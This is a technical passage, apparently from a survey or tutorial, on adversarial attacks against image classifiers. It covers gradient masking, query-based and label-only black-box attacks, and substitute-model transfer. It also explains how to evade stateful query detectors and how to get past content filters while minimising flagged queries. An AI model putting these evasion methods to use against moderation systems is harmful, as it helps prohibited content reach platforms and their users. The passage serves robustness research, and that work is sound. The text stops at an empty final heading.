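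∇ₓ E_r[L(f_r(x), y)] = E_r[∇ₓ L(f_r(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σ_j ∇ₓ L(f_{r_j}(x), y).

At each step, the attacker samples the defense's randomness n times, computes a gradient for each draw and averages them. Suppose one entry of the gradient is 1 on average, with normal noise of standard deviation 3. A single draw gives the wrong sign 37% of the time. Averaging 10 draws reduces this to about 15%, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.04%. The attack needs more computation because of the randomness, but the adversarial examples still exist.

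The last group of defenses runs a long computation before classifying, such as a loop that gradually replaces the input with a similar but more typical image. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by another factor for each round of the loop, so the gradient vanishes or explodes. A hundred factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred factors of 1.5 to about 4 × 10¹⁷. To avoid differentiating through the loop g, the attacker can look for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and search over z instead of the input x. The gradient of the classifier's output f(h(z)) then doesn't involve the loop.

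### What happened to nine published defenses

Athalye and colleagues used these remedies to attack the nine defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. The attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, showing that their robustness had been overestimated.

| Defense | Problem for the attacker | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
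|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Non-differentiable step | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as rebuilding the image from clean patches | Non-differentiable and partly random | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the input toward a more typical image | Vanishing gradients | 46% | 9% |

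The paper that introduced the random-resizing defense said that an attack over more of the random patterns was computationally impossible. EOT succeeded against the defense, even though the attackers counted an image as a success only if the model misclassified it in all ten trials.

Reformulation contributed least in practice. The attack on PixelDefend used BPDA instead. Attacks only partly defeated Defense-GAN, which replaces each input with a similar image from a generative model. Searching over that model's outputs found adversarial examples that would have defeated a perfect version of the defense. The actual defense finds its replacement by an imperfect search, which altered those examples enough that they no longer worked. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images.

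### Signs that an attack is failing

The same paper lists five warning signs that a good result may come from masking. In each, an attack does worse than it logically should.

- *A black-box attack succeeds where a white-box attack fails.* An attacker with the parameters can do anything a black-box attacker can, including ignoring the gradients. If the black-box attack does better, the adversarial examples were there and the gradient search missed them. With adversarial training added, thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another model.
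- *One step works better than many.* An iterative attack has more chances to correct its direction. If it does worse than a single step, it has probably become stuck.
- *Success stays below 100% with an unlimited budget.* An attacker with no limit can replace the image with one from another class. Even at ε = 0.5 in the L∞ norm, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray, which leaves at most 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes.
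- *Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.* Random changes mostly cancel out in high dimensions, so a working gradient should easily beat them.
- *A larger budget doesn't increase success.* Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one.

The first sign is the most useful because checking it requires only a second attack of a different kind, with no judgment about step sizes or iterations. But a defense that shows none of the signs may still be weak, because the black-box attack can fail too. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) warns that black-box attacks can be weak against randomized ensembles, groups of models from which the system picks at random. The resilient model it studies is fully differentiable, so checking a network for non-differentiable parts isn't enough to rule out gradient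 masking.

### Why adaptive attacks are hard to standardize

By 2020, the designers of almost every new defense tested it against some adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen such defenses from major conferences and used existing techniques to reduce the accuracy of all thirteen well below the published figures. The designers had often taken an attack that broke an earlier defense and reused it without adapting it to the new one.

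One of the thirteen defenses, k-winners-take-all, is designed to mask gradients. It keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the loss consists of many small plateaus with jumps between them. The gradient gives the slope of the current plateau, which is a poor guide to the direction of the next jump. Tramèr and colleagues therefore estimated an average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each of 100 steps. Accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. This attack takes two million evaluations per image, a thousand times as many as the most thorough PGD test in the previous section, so the defense increases the computation an attacker needs but does not prevent the attack.

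Another defense failed when Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal of the attack. The defense added noise to each input and rejected the input if the logits changed too much. Its designers, who had already tried EOT, reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that PGD produces examples with unusually high confidence, while the Carlini–Wagner attack produces examples unusually close to the boundary, and that the detector picks up both. They instead tried to make each adversarial example's logits match those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector then caught 17% of the attacks, and none when they combined the new goal with EOT.

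Tramèr and colleagues concluded from cases like these that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. This makes defenses hard to compare, because the result depends on the tester's skill and available time.

### Adversarial training

Two of the nine defenses from 2018 did not rely on masking, and both were forms of *adversarial training*. Ordinary training chooses the parameters θ that minimize the average loss on the training data. Adversarial training minimizes the average worst-case loss:

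min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

The inner maximization is the attacker's fixed-budget problem. For each batch of images, training runs an attack such as PGD to find a harmful δ, then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10, so each update took eight gradient evaluations instead of one.

Adversarial training survived because it changes the decision boundary itself. It produces an ordinary network without rounding, randomness or loops, so attackers can compute its gradients as usual. Athalye and colleagues found no more adversarial examples for the network by Mądry and colleagues than its designers had reported, and it kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. The other survivor, a variant that trains on attacks computed on an earlier model, kept about 15% at half that budget, and its designers had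 claimed little more. Mądry and colleagues had also run the checks for gradient masking themselves.

Whether adversarial training makes a network robust depends on the attack used in training. If the attack rarely finds the harmful changes, the network can lower its training loss by making the attack fail instead of becoming robust. This happened with thermometer encoding, which was combined with adversarial training that used a weak attack introduced alongside it. The reported accuracy was 80%, but BPDA reduced it to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves by itself. The 0.16% accuracy for k-winners-take-all also came from an adversarially trained network. Adding a gradient-masking defense to adversarial training can therefore make a network less robust, because the defense spoils the gradients that the training needs.

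Adversarial training against L∞ changes gives a network only limited protection under other norms, and it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as empirically robust, but lists both problems and adds that the method scales poorly with model size.

### The RobustBench record

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, handles the problem of adaptive attacks by restricting which defenses it accepts. Entries must generally have non-zero gradients, and must not use randomness or contain an optimization loop. These conditions closely match the three kinds of masking. RobustBench tests entries with AutoAttack and also accepts results from adaptive attacks when they reduce accuracy further.

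By late 2020, RobustBench listed the following for CIFAR-10, at 8/255 in the L∞ norm.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best model without extra training data | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Best model overall | 91.10% | 65.87% |

Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% accuracy under their own attack in 2017, and three years of better attacks lowered that figure by less than two percentage points. Such a small drop is much stronger evidence of robustness than one good result from a defense's own designers.

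Progress since then has been slow. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party list of three RobustBench results dated 2026, ranks a 2023 model by Peng et al. first, with 71.1% at the same budget. The official record may be higher. All these figures are for 32-by-32 images, so they don't show how well the methods work on ImageNet, where adversarial training takes far more compute.

The entry rules do not exclude every defense that masks gradients. In the 2020 list, a k-winners-take-all network had 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. That figure is probably much too high, because Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of another such network to 0.16%, though the two networks had different architectures and so aren't exactly comparable.

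### A classifier trained by reinforcement learning

Zou and colleagues recently tested these ideas with a reinforcement-learning classifier. During training, it guessed half of the labels at random to encourage exploration. Training took about 300 minutes, compared with 20 for conventional training, and accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 88.5% rather than 90.7%.

The new network's 56% accuracy under PGD came from a test with an L2 budget of 7.0, which is 14 times the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 and lets the attacker change every value in the image by 32 steps out of 255. High accuracy under such a large budget is suspicious, and other results in the paper show that the attack was failing. L∞ PGD at 16/255 reduced the new network's accuracy to 4.18%. Every change allowed in that test has an L2 length of at most 3.48, so it is also allowed under an L2 budget of 3.5. Yet L2 PGD at 3.5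 left the accuracy at 65.52%. If both tests used the same trained network, the L2 result overstated its robustness by at least 61 percentage points. The L2 attack was also too weak against the conventional network, whose accuracy was 14.26% in the L2 test and 0.29% in the L∞ test.

The black-box results support the same conclusion. Adversarial examples made on the conventional network, with the same L2 budget of 7.0, reduced the new network's accuracy to 8.29%. An attacker who never used the target's gradients did far better than one who did, which is an extreme case of the first warning sign.

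The advantage also disappears under AutoAttack. Its first gradient attack left the new network with 16.71% accuracy and the conventional one with 15.42%. After Square Attack, which uses only queries, accuracy was 11.96% and 11.6%. Zou and colleagues present the second pair of figures as results for Square Attack alone, but the figures seem to show accuracy after all the attacks up to that point, because the FAB figures are identical to those of the preceding attack for every network. The paper gives the perturbation budget as 7.0 without naming a norm. A budget of 7/255 in L∞ would fit, because the first pair of figures lies between the same networks' accuracies under L∞ PGD at 4/255 and 8/255.

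Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave a more durable result, with 32.41% left at the end of the suite, compared with 19.55% for conventional training plus adversarial training. However, the baseline was weak because its adversarial training used single-step FGSM at only 3/255. On the harder CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 datasets, the advantage shrank to about one percentage point.

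Zou and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not try an attack designed for their networks. Since successive PGD steps on the new network partly oppose each other, an obvious next test is to average the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, as Tramèr and colleagues did when attacking the k-winners-take-all defense.

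## Attacks that use only queries

An attacker who cannot read a model's parameters cannot run the backward pass, but can still alter an input, submit it and see how the output changes. Each submission is a query, and this section counts the queries an attack needs instead of its gradient evaluations. The number of queries depends heavily on whether the model returns confidence scores or only a label.

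### Estimating the gradient from scores

Scores are enough to compute the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. To learn how the loss depends on the i-th input value, the attacker raises that value by a small amount h and queries again:

∂L/∂x_i ≈ (L(x + h·e_i) − L(x)) / h,

where e_i is 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. This *forward difference* takes one query for L(x) and one more for every input value, so a full gradient estimate for a 32-by-32 color image, with its 3,072 values, takes 3,073 queries. Twenty steps of PGD would take 61,460. A *symmetric difference*, which compares x + h·e_i with x − h·e_i and divides by 2h, is more accurate because its error shrinks with h² instead of h, but it needs 6,144 queries for the same image. The cost grows with the size of the image. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, put a single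 forward-difference estimate for Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 268,203 input values, at 268,204 queries.

Rounding can also hide the effect of changing a single value. In the linear classifier from the earlier examples, changing one value by a whole pixel step, 1/255, moves the score by only 0.00008, so a service that rounds its scores to three decimals would usually return the same number. Changing all 3,072 values at once by the same step, each in the right direction, moves the score by 0.24, which is easy to see.

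ZOO, short for "zeroth order optimization" (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), uses symmetric differences but updates the input without first estimating the full gradient. It chooses one input value at random, estimates its slope with two queries, changes that value immediately and moves on to another. In practice, the attack handled 128 values at a time. Its loss is the Carlini–Wagner margin, with log-probabilities in place of the logits, which the attacker can't see. This substitution doesn't change the margin, because each log-probability is its logit minus the same number, so log p_i − log p_t equals z_i − z_t.

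On CIFAR-10, ZOO fooled the network on every image in the untargeted test, with an average L2 distance of 0.200, compared with 0.180 for the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues searched over 32-by-32 patterns enlarged to the size of the photograph and stopped after 1,500 rounds, or about 384,000 queries. The attack fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of images, with changes about three times as large as those of the white-box attack. For one difficult image, a bagel, the attack took 15,227 rounds, or roughly 3.9 million queries, to make the model label it "grand piano".

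ZOO also needs an interface that accepts finer pixel values than an ordinary image file can store. Its h was 0.0001, about a fortieth of the smallest step between pixel values in such a file, so saving the image would round the change away.

### Random directions

*Natural evolution strategies* (NES) change all the values at once. The attacker draws a vector u whose entries are independent standard normal numbers, queries x + σu and x − σu for some small σ, and repeats this for n vectors. The estimate is

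ĝ = (1/n) Σ_j [ (L(x + σu_j) − L(x − σu_j)) / 2σ ] · u_j.

The fraction approximates g·u_j, the slope of the loss in direction u_j. Multiplying it by u_j gives a vector whose i-th entry is g_i times the square of u_j's i-th entry, plus terms that average to zero. The square averages 1, so the estimate averages to g.

Any single estimate is rough. On the 3,072-input linear classifier, when the estimate uses 50 directions (100 queries), each entry has the correct sign about 55% of the time. A sign step of 8/255 then lowers the score by about 0.20, compared with 1.93 when every sign is correct, but the estimate takes only about a thirtieth as many queries.

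A rough estimate of the gradient is often enough to fool a classifier. In one experiment, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry gave an FGSM attacker the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the input values and random signs for the rest. A single step at ε = 0.05 still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of ImageNet images.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used NES gradient estimates in PGD to attack Inception-v3. Every attack had a randomly chosen target class and an L∞ budget of 0.05. With access to the model's full scores, the attack reached its target on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries, less than a twentieth of what one complete forward-difference gradient estimate would take.

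They also ran the attack with less information. When the model returned only its top label and that label's score, the attacker had to keep the target class on top to see its score, so the attack started from an image of that class and gradually blended in the original. The median rose to 49,624 queries. When the model returned only the label, the attacker measured how often the target label survived random noise and used this frequency as a score. Each such score takes many queries, and the median rose to 2.7 million, with a success rate of 90% on a smaller sample of 100 images. Hiding the scores therefore made this family of attacks need about 230 times as many queries on the same model and at the same budget.

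### Using what the attacker already knows about the gradient

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues showed that NES is close to the best possible gradient estimator when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient. Reducing the number of queries further requires prior knowledge, and they found two useful kinds.

The first is the gradient at the previous step. Along the path of an NES attack, successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Starting every estimate from nothing wastes most of what the earlier queries revealed. Neighboring pixels are the other source. The loss tends to respond to them in similar ways, so the attacker can estimate one number for a whole tile of pixels. Tiles of k by k pixels reduce the number of unknowns by a factor of k². (ZOO's enlarged 32-by-32 pattern relied on the same similarity.)

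The Bandits attack keeps a running estimate of the gradient. In each round, it tests two slightly different versions of the estimate and moves the estimate toward the better one. The table shows untargeted L∞ attacks on Inception-v3, limited to 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Failure rate | Average queries, all its successes | Average queries, images where NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
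| Bandits, earlier steps only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandits, earlier steps and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

On the images that both attacks could handle, using earlier steps saved 30% of the queries compared with NES. Its average query count in the middle row is slightly higher only because it also succeeded on harder images that NES had failed on.

### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) makes random changes to the input and keeps those that help, without estimating the gradient.

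1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and color channel, add +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. Its size follows a fixed schedule, from large to small.
3. For each color channel, choose +ε or −ε at random and set the perturbation to that value throughout the square. Clip the image to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Query the model. If the lead of the correct class over the best other class has shrunk, keep the change. Otherwise, go back to the previous image.
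5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the label changes or the queries run out.

In the ImageNet tests, the first squares covered 5% of the image, making them about 50 pixels on a side in a 224-by-224 photograph.

Step 4 only compares the scores of two images. It doesn't estimate the slope of the loss from a tiny step, so it doesn't matter whether the slope at the current image is zero, is erratic or points the wrong way. The changes are large enough to jump across small plateaus in the loss. But if a model is so confident that its interface returns exactly 1.00 for "cat" before and after every change, the comparison can't show which changes help.

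The shape of the changes strongly affects how many queries the attack needs. A convolutional network applies small square filters across the image, and for a given number of changed pixels, a square fully covers the most filter positions. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, the attack took 73 queries on average with squares. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the same number of changed pixels at random and gave each its own sign, it took 401. The stripes in step 1 reduced the median number of queries from 26 to 11.

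The median on another network, VGG-16, was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the images. This result partly reflects how weak undefended networks of that period were. The budget was also large, since 0.05 is nearly 13 steps out of 255.

Square Attack is most useful for testing defenses. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained against L∞ changes, masks its gradients when the attacker works under an L2 budget. At an L2 budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts left it with 36.0% accuracy, while one run of Square Attack with 10,000 queries left 2.4%. AutoAttack includes a query attack because of such gaps. PGD is sometimes the stronger attack, however. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with a penalty on large logits, PGD with 100 restarts left 1.7% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 16/255, while Square Attack left 7.2%.

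### Finding the boundary from labels

When the model returns only a label, most small changes to an image give the attacker no information, because the label changes only when the image crosses the decision boundary. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) gives this as the reason label-only attacks have to confine their search to a narrow region around the boundary.

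An attacker can find the boundary with few queries. The attacker needs the original image and any other image, however different, that the model labels differently. The label must change somewhere on the straight line between them. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends are on different sides of the boundary, and repeats. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to within 1/1,024 of the distance between the images. If that L2 distance is 20, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.02. But this crossing may be far from the boundary point nearest the original image, so the attacker spends the rest of the attack looking for a crossing closer to the original.

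The Boundary Attack does this with a random walk. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) started an untargeted attack from an image of pure noise and a targeted one from a real image of the target class. In each round, the attacker takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original image unchanged, then queries the model with the result. If the label is still wrong, the attacker takes a small step toward the original, queries again and keeps the new image if the label is still wrong.

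The attacker also uses the labels to set the step sizes. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of the sideways steps taken close to it should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the attacker shortens them. The attacker shortens the inward step when it fails too often, and the attack ends when that step is close to zero.

On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million queries on average, while the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. The final changes typically had a root-mean-square size of less than a tenth of the smallest step in pixel value. Saving the image as an ordinary file would probably erase much of such a change, so a real attacker could not use the precision that many of the queries added. In a targeted example, about 10,000 queries were enough to produce an image that people clearly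 saw as a cat but the model still labeled "Dalmatian".

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial Clarifai models that recognized brands and celebrities, using only the name the service returned. The attack worked, but most of the changes were much larger than on ResNet-50, with a root-mean-square size of roughly 8 to 25 pixel steps, and some images had slightly visible noise.

### HopSkipJump

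The Boundary Attack discards most of the information from its failed steps. If a sideways step restores the correct label, the misclassified side of the boundary lies in the opposite direction. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) used this information to estimate the boundary's direction. *Back in Black* (2021) describes the attack as a cycle that begins with a noisy, misclassified image.

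1. Use binary search to move to the boundary between this image and the original.
2. Send B probes, each a small random step u_b away from the boundary point. Record φ_b = +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct.
3. Average the probes with these signs, (1/B) Σ_b φ_b·u_b. The result points approximately straight across the boundary, toward the wrong side.
4. Step in that direction, then return to the first part of the cycle.

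The average works because it adds each probe on the wrong side and subtracts each probe on the correct side. Every term then points partly toward the wrong side, and the sideways components mostly cancel.

At the boundary, labels reveal the direction about as well as scores do. If the boundary is flat and the image has 3,072 values, 100 label-only probes give an estimate with a cosine similarity to the true direction of about 0.14. An NES estimate from 100 queries with full scores has a similarity of about 0.13 to the true gradient, since it uses two queries for each direction. A label-only attack needs more queries overall because the attacker has to start far from the original image, find the boundary again after every step and follow it inward as it curves. An attacker with scores can start at the original image and stop as soon as the label changes.

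HopSkipJump has targeted and untargeted versions for both the L2 and L∞ norms. In tests by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, it needed significantly fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks, including the Boundary Attack.

### Searching over directions

*A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) separates random walks from label-only attacks that treat the problem as ordinary optimization. In one such attack, the attacker measures how far an input must move in a given direction before its label changes, and searches for the direction with the shortest distance.

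Measuring each distance by binary search takes about ten queries, so comparing two directions takes about 20. *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of these queries, because the attacker needs to know only which distance is shorter. The attacker picks one radius and queries both directions at that radius. If one produces a wrong label and the other doesn't, the first is better. If both succeed, the attacker tries a smaller radius, and if both fail, a larger one. When the radius is near the median distance for random directions, each direction has about a 50% chance of success, so about half of comparisons end after two queries. A second version uses the distribution of these distances to choose the radius.

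An attacker can also save queries by using the geometry of the boundary. Suppose the attacker is at a boundary point an L2 distance of 2 from the original, and the line between them makes an angle of 60° with the estimated perpendicular to the boundary. If the boundary were flat, its nearest point to the original would be at a distance of 2 × cos 60° = 1. The attacker can jump straight to that point and use binary search to correct for curvature. DeepFool uses the same reasoning but computes the direction, whereas this attacker estimates it and ends up at the wrong point if the estimate is poor.

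Recent work mostly refines these ideas. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) aims to estimate the gradient's signs with fewer queries, and *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses substitute models to guide the search. *GuidedRay* (2026) is a targeted attack that uses one or more images of the target class to choose its directions. Such images are usually easy to find, but they are extra information that an untargeted attacker doesn't need.

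### Query counts

The following results are historical. All the target models are undefended ImageNet classifiers from before 2018.

| Attack and year | Output seen | Goal | Norm and budget | Target model | Median queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, 2017 | Scores | Untargeted | L2, no fixed budget | Inception-v3 | Limit of about 384,000 | 88.9% |
| NES, 2018 | Scores | Targeted | L∞, 0.05 | Inception-v3 | 11,550 | 99.2% |
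| NES, 2018 | Label only | Targeted | L∞, 0.05 | Inception-v3 | 2.7 million | 90% |
| Bandits, 2018 (tested in 2019) | Scores | Untargeted | L∞, 0.05 | ResNet-50 | 136 | 98.6% |
| Square Attack, 2019 | Scores | Untargeted | L∞, 0.05 | ResNet-50 | 11 | 100% |
| Square Attack, 2019 | Scores | Untargeted | L2, 5 | ResNet-50 | 170 | 99.3% |
| Boundary Attack, 2017 | Label only | Untargeted | L2, no fixed budget | ResNet-50 | 1.2 million (mean) | Runs until it converges |

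Only some of these rows are comparable. The two NES rows share a model, budget and goal, and so do the Bandits row and the first Square Attack row. The thousandfold difference in queries between NES and Square Attack doesn't measure their relative efficiency, because NES had to reach one particular class out of 1,000, while Square Attack could stop at any wrong label. The Boundary Attack figure counts the queries used to make the change as small as possible, and an attacker who only needed to keep the change within a fixed budget would stop much earlier.

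By 2026, researchers were testing attacks with far fewer queries. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) compared several attacks that use the model's scores, with a limit of 100 queries per image. The table gives results for ResNet-50 and for the Swin transformer, a newer design. The averages include only successful attacks.

| Attack | ResNet-50: success | ResNet-50: average queries | Swin: success | Swin: average queries |
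|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFlow | 18.6% | 18.3 | 4.1% | 24.0 |
| DIFAttack | 46.7% | 37.0 | 23.9% | 45.8 |
| CGAttack | 44.0% | 18.1 | 19.5% | 26.1 |
| MCGAttack | 82.6% | 4.2 | 23.8% | 30.8 |

MCGAttack averaged only 4.2 queries, largely because the attacker had already trained a generator of perturbations on substitute models. This training helped much less against Swin. AdvFlow, which combines NES with a generative model of images and uses no substitute model, failed on most images under this limit.

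Song and colleagues' attack had a higher success rate than all four on every model tested, and the lowest average number of queries on seven of the eight. It doesn't limit changes to the image by a norm or budget. A language model proposes an edit, such as different weather or a new background, an image generator makes it, and the attack uses the target's scores to choose which edits to develop further. The language model also rejects images that look implausible or no longer show the same subject. The attack does need few queries, but it has much more freedom than under a budget of 8/255, and a language model's judgment is weaker evidence than a small norm that the correct label hasn't changed. The query count also leaves out the computation needed to generate the images.

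An attacker who sends more queries spends more money and time and runs a greater risk of discovery. In 2018, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, the median NES attack with scores would have cost about $22, and the median label-only attack about $6,500. Rate limits can be a greater obstacle than the price. At ten queries per second, the 2.7 million queries of the median label-only attack would take more than three days.

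### Defenses that remember queries

Nearly all of these attacks submit long series of almost identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. A service can therefore detect them by storing the images it receives and looking for near-duplicates. This defense leaves the model unchanged, so it does not stop an attacker who obtains the parameters or gets an adversarial example from elsewhere.

The best-known system of this kind is Blacklight, which Li, Shan and colleagues introduced in 2022. Comparing every new image with every stored one would be too slow, so Blacklight gives each image a short fingerprint. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, computes a hash (a short code that changes completely if any of its input changes) for every run of consecutive values, and keeps a small set of these hashes as the fingerprint. Two images that share many hashes are probably near-duplicates. With runs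 of 20 values, a 32-by-32 color image has 3,053 runs, and changing a single value, as ZOO does, affects at most 20 of them. Changing a square 7 pixels wide, about the size of Square Attack's first squares on such an image, affects at most 280 runs, or 9%, if the image is stored pixel by pixel.

Li and colleagues reported that Blacklight detected all eight attacks they tried, often after just a few queries. Blacklight compares images no matter who sent them, so an attacker can't avoid detection by opening more accounts.

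Those attacks were not designed to avoid stateful defenses such as Blacklight, which reject queries that are too similar to earlier ones. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, used the rejections to adapt the attacks. Their attacker first tests how different two queries must be for the second to be accepted, then chooses probes and steps just large enough to pass. With this change, existing attacks that had almost never succeeded against Blacklight and similar defenses almost always succeeded on several datasets. Wider probes estimate the boundary near the current image less accurately, but NES and HopSkipJump can work with rough estimates. The defender could reject less similar images too, but would then also reject more ordinary users, who upload several shots of the same scene or successive frames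 of a video.

### When some queries cost more than others

Counting all queries equally makes sense for a service that labels holiday photographs, but less sense for a filter that blocks prohibited images. A query that the filter flags may get the account suspended, while one that passes attracts no attention. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argued in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that researchers should count flagged queries separately.

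The usual label-only attacks produce many flagged images. The Boundary Attack adjusts its sideways steps so that about half return to the correct side of the boundary, where the filter flags them. In 1.2 million queries, this would produce hundreds of thousands of flagged images. HopSkipJump's probes also fall on both sides in roughly equal numbers.

An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more queries in total. Binary search over 1,024 positions takes ten queries, of which about five are flagged. The attacker could instead start on the side that passes and move toward the original in blocks of 32 positions until the filter flags an image. The attacker would then go back one block and move forward one position at a time until the filter flags another. This takes about 33 queries on average, with at most two flagged. It is better for the attacker if one flagged query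 is worse than about nine unflagged ones.

Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several label-only attacks along these lines. The new versions made fewer flagged queries, at best several times fewer, but often needed many more queries overall. This could make them easier to detect if the filter also stores the queries it receives, because a long series of small steps toward the original is the kind of pattern Blacklight detects.

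## Attacks built on a substitute model

Query attacks have to send the target new queries for every image. An attacker can instead build a substitute model once, use its gradients to create adversarial examples, and rely on those examples to transfer to the target.

### Training a substitute from the target's labels

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues used a seven-step attack on a network that the online service MetaMind had trained for them on MNIST digits. The network had an accuracy of 94.97% and returned only labels. They knew neither its architecture nor its parameters.

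1. Collect a few typical inputs. The researchers tried 150 images from the MNIST test set and, separately, 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Send the images to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the substitute on those labels.
5. For every image x in the set, add a new image x + λ · sign(∇F_c(x)). Here c is the label the target gave x, F_c is the substitute's output for that label, and λ is 0.1. This doubles the set.
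6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for six rounds.
7. Run FGSM on the substitute and send the results to the target.

Step 5 is meant to find inputs where the substitute's output changes quickly, since labels there give the most information about where the boundaries lie. Substitutes trained on images of random noise learned nothing. A positive λ increases the score for c, which usually moves the new image away from the substitute's boundary, while a negative λ moves it toward the boundary. Papernot and colleagues found that switching the sign of λ every few rounds gave a better imitation. They suggested that this is because repeated steps in one direction push images out of the valid pixel range, but the improvement could also come from having more images near the boundary.

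After six rounds, the substitute built from MNIST images had 81.20% accuracy on digits, and the one built from trackpad drawings had 67.00%. At ε = 0.3, MetaMind's network mislabeled 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with the first substitute and 78.72% of those made with the second. So a substitute that misclassified a third of digits was still accurate enough to use in an attack. In a similar test on traffic signs, adversarial examples from the least accurate of three substitutes transferred about as well as those from the others, or better.

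The trackpad attack used about 6,400 labels, after which the attacker could attack any number of images. The researchers attacked 10,000, so training took less than one query per image. The doubling in step 5 requires many queries if it continues, so they also tried adding only κ randomly chosen images per round after round σ. With n starting images and ρ rounds, this reduces the number of queries from n·2^ρ to n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). For n = 100, σ = 3, κ = 400 and ρ = 6, the number falls from 6,400 to 2,000.

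Matching the target's architecture seems to help the attacker, although Papernot and colleagues concluded that the substitute's architecture matters little. On a target they had trained themselves, a substitute with the same architecture reached a transfer rate of 75.74% at ε = 0.4, while eight other architectures ranged from 43.48% to 65.95%. A gray-box attacker who knew the architecture could therefore have gained about ten percentage points over the best of the other eight.

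Only the substitute has to be differentiable, so the attack also works on targets that have no gradients. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), it worked on decision trees and nearest-neighbor classifiers. Even a simple substitute can be effective. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%, respectively, of the adversarial examples made with logistic regression substitutes. Gradient masking doesn't prevent the attack, because a substitute trained on labels doesn't reproduce the rounding or randomness that interferes with the target's gradients.

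### Attacks that never query the target

Some attackers skip the labeling and use a model they downloaded or trained on similar data. The service then has no queries to detect until the finished image arrives, but the attacker gets no feedback and must rely on the two models responding alike.

A straight-line approximation shows how alike they need to be. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss and θ the angle between g and the substitute's gradient. An attacker who takes a step of L2 length ε along the substitute's gradient raises the target's loss by about

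ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ.

A white-box attacker would increase the loss by about ε‖g‖₂. Demontis et al. (2019) identified both factors, the size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the substitute's, and a third, the variability of the substitute's loss surface. If the alignment, cos θ, is 0.3, the attacker needs a budget about 3.3 times as large as a white-box attacker's for the same effect. Random noise is far less effective, since in 3,072 dimensions it typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given direction.

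### Methods that raise transfer

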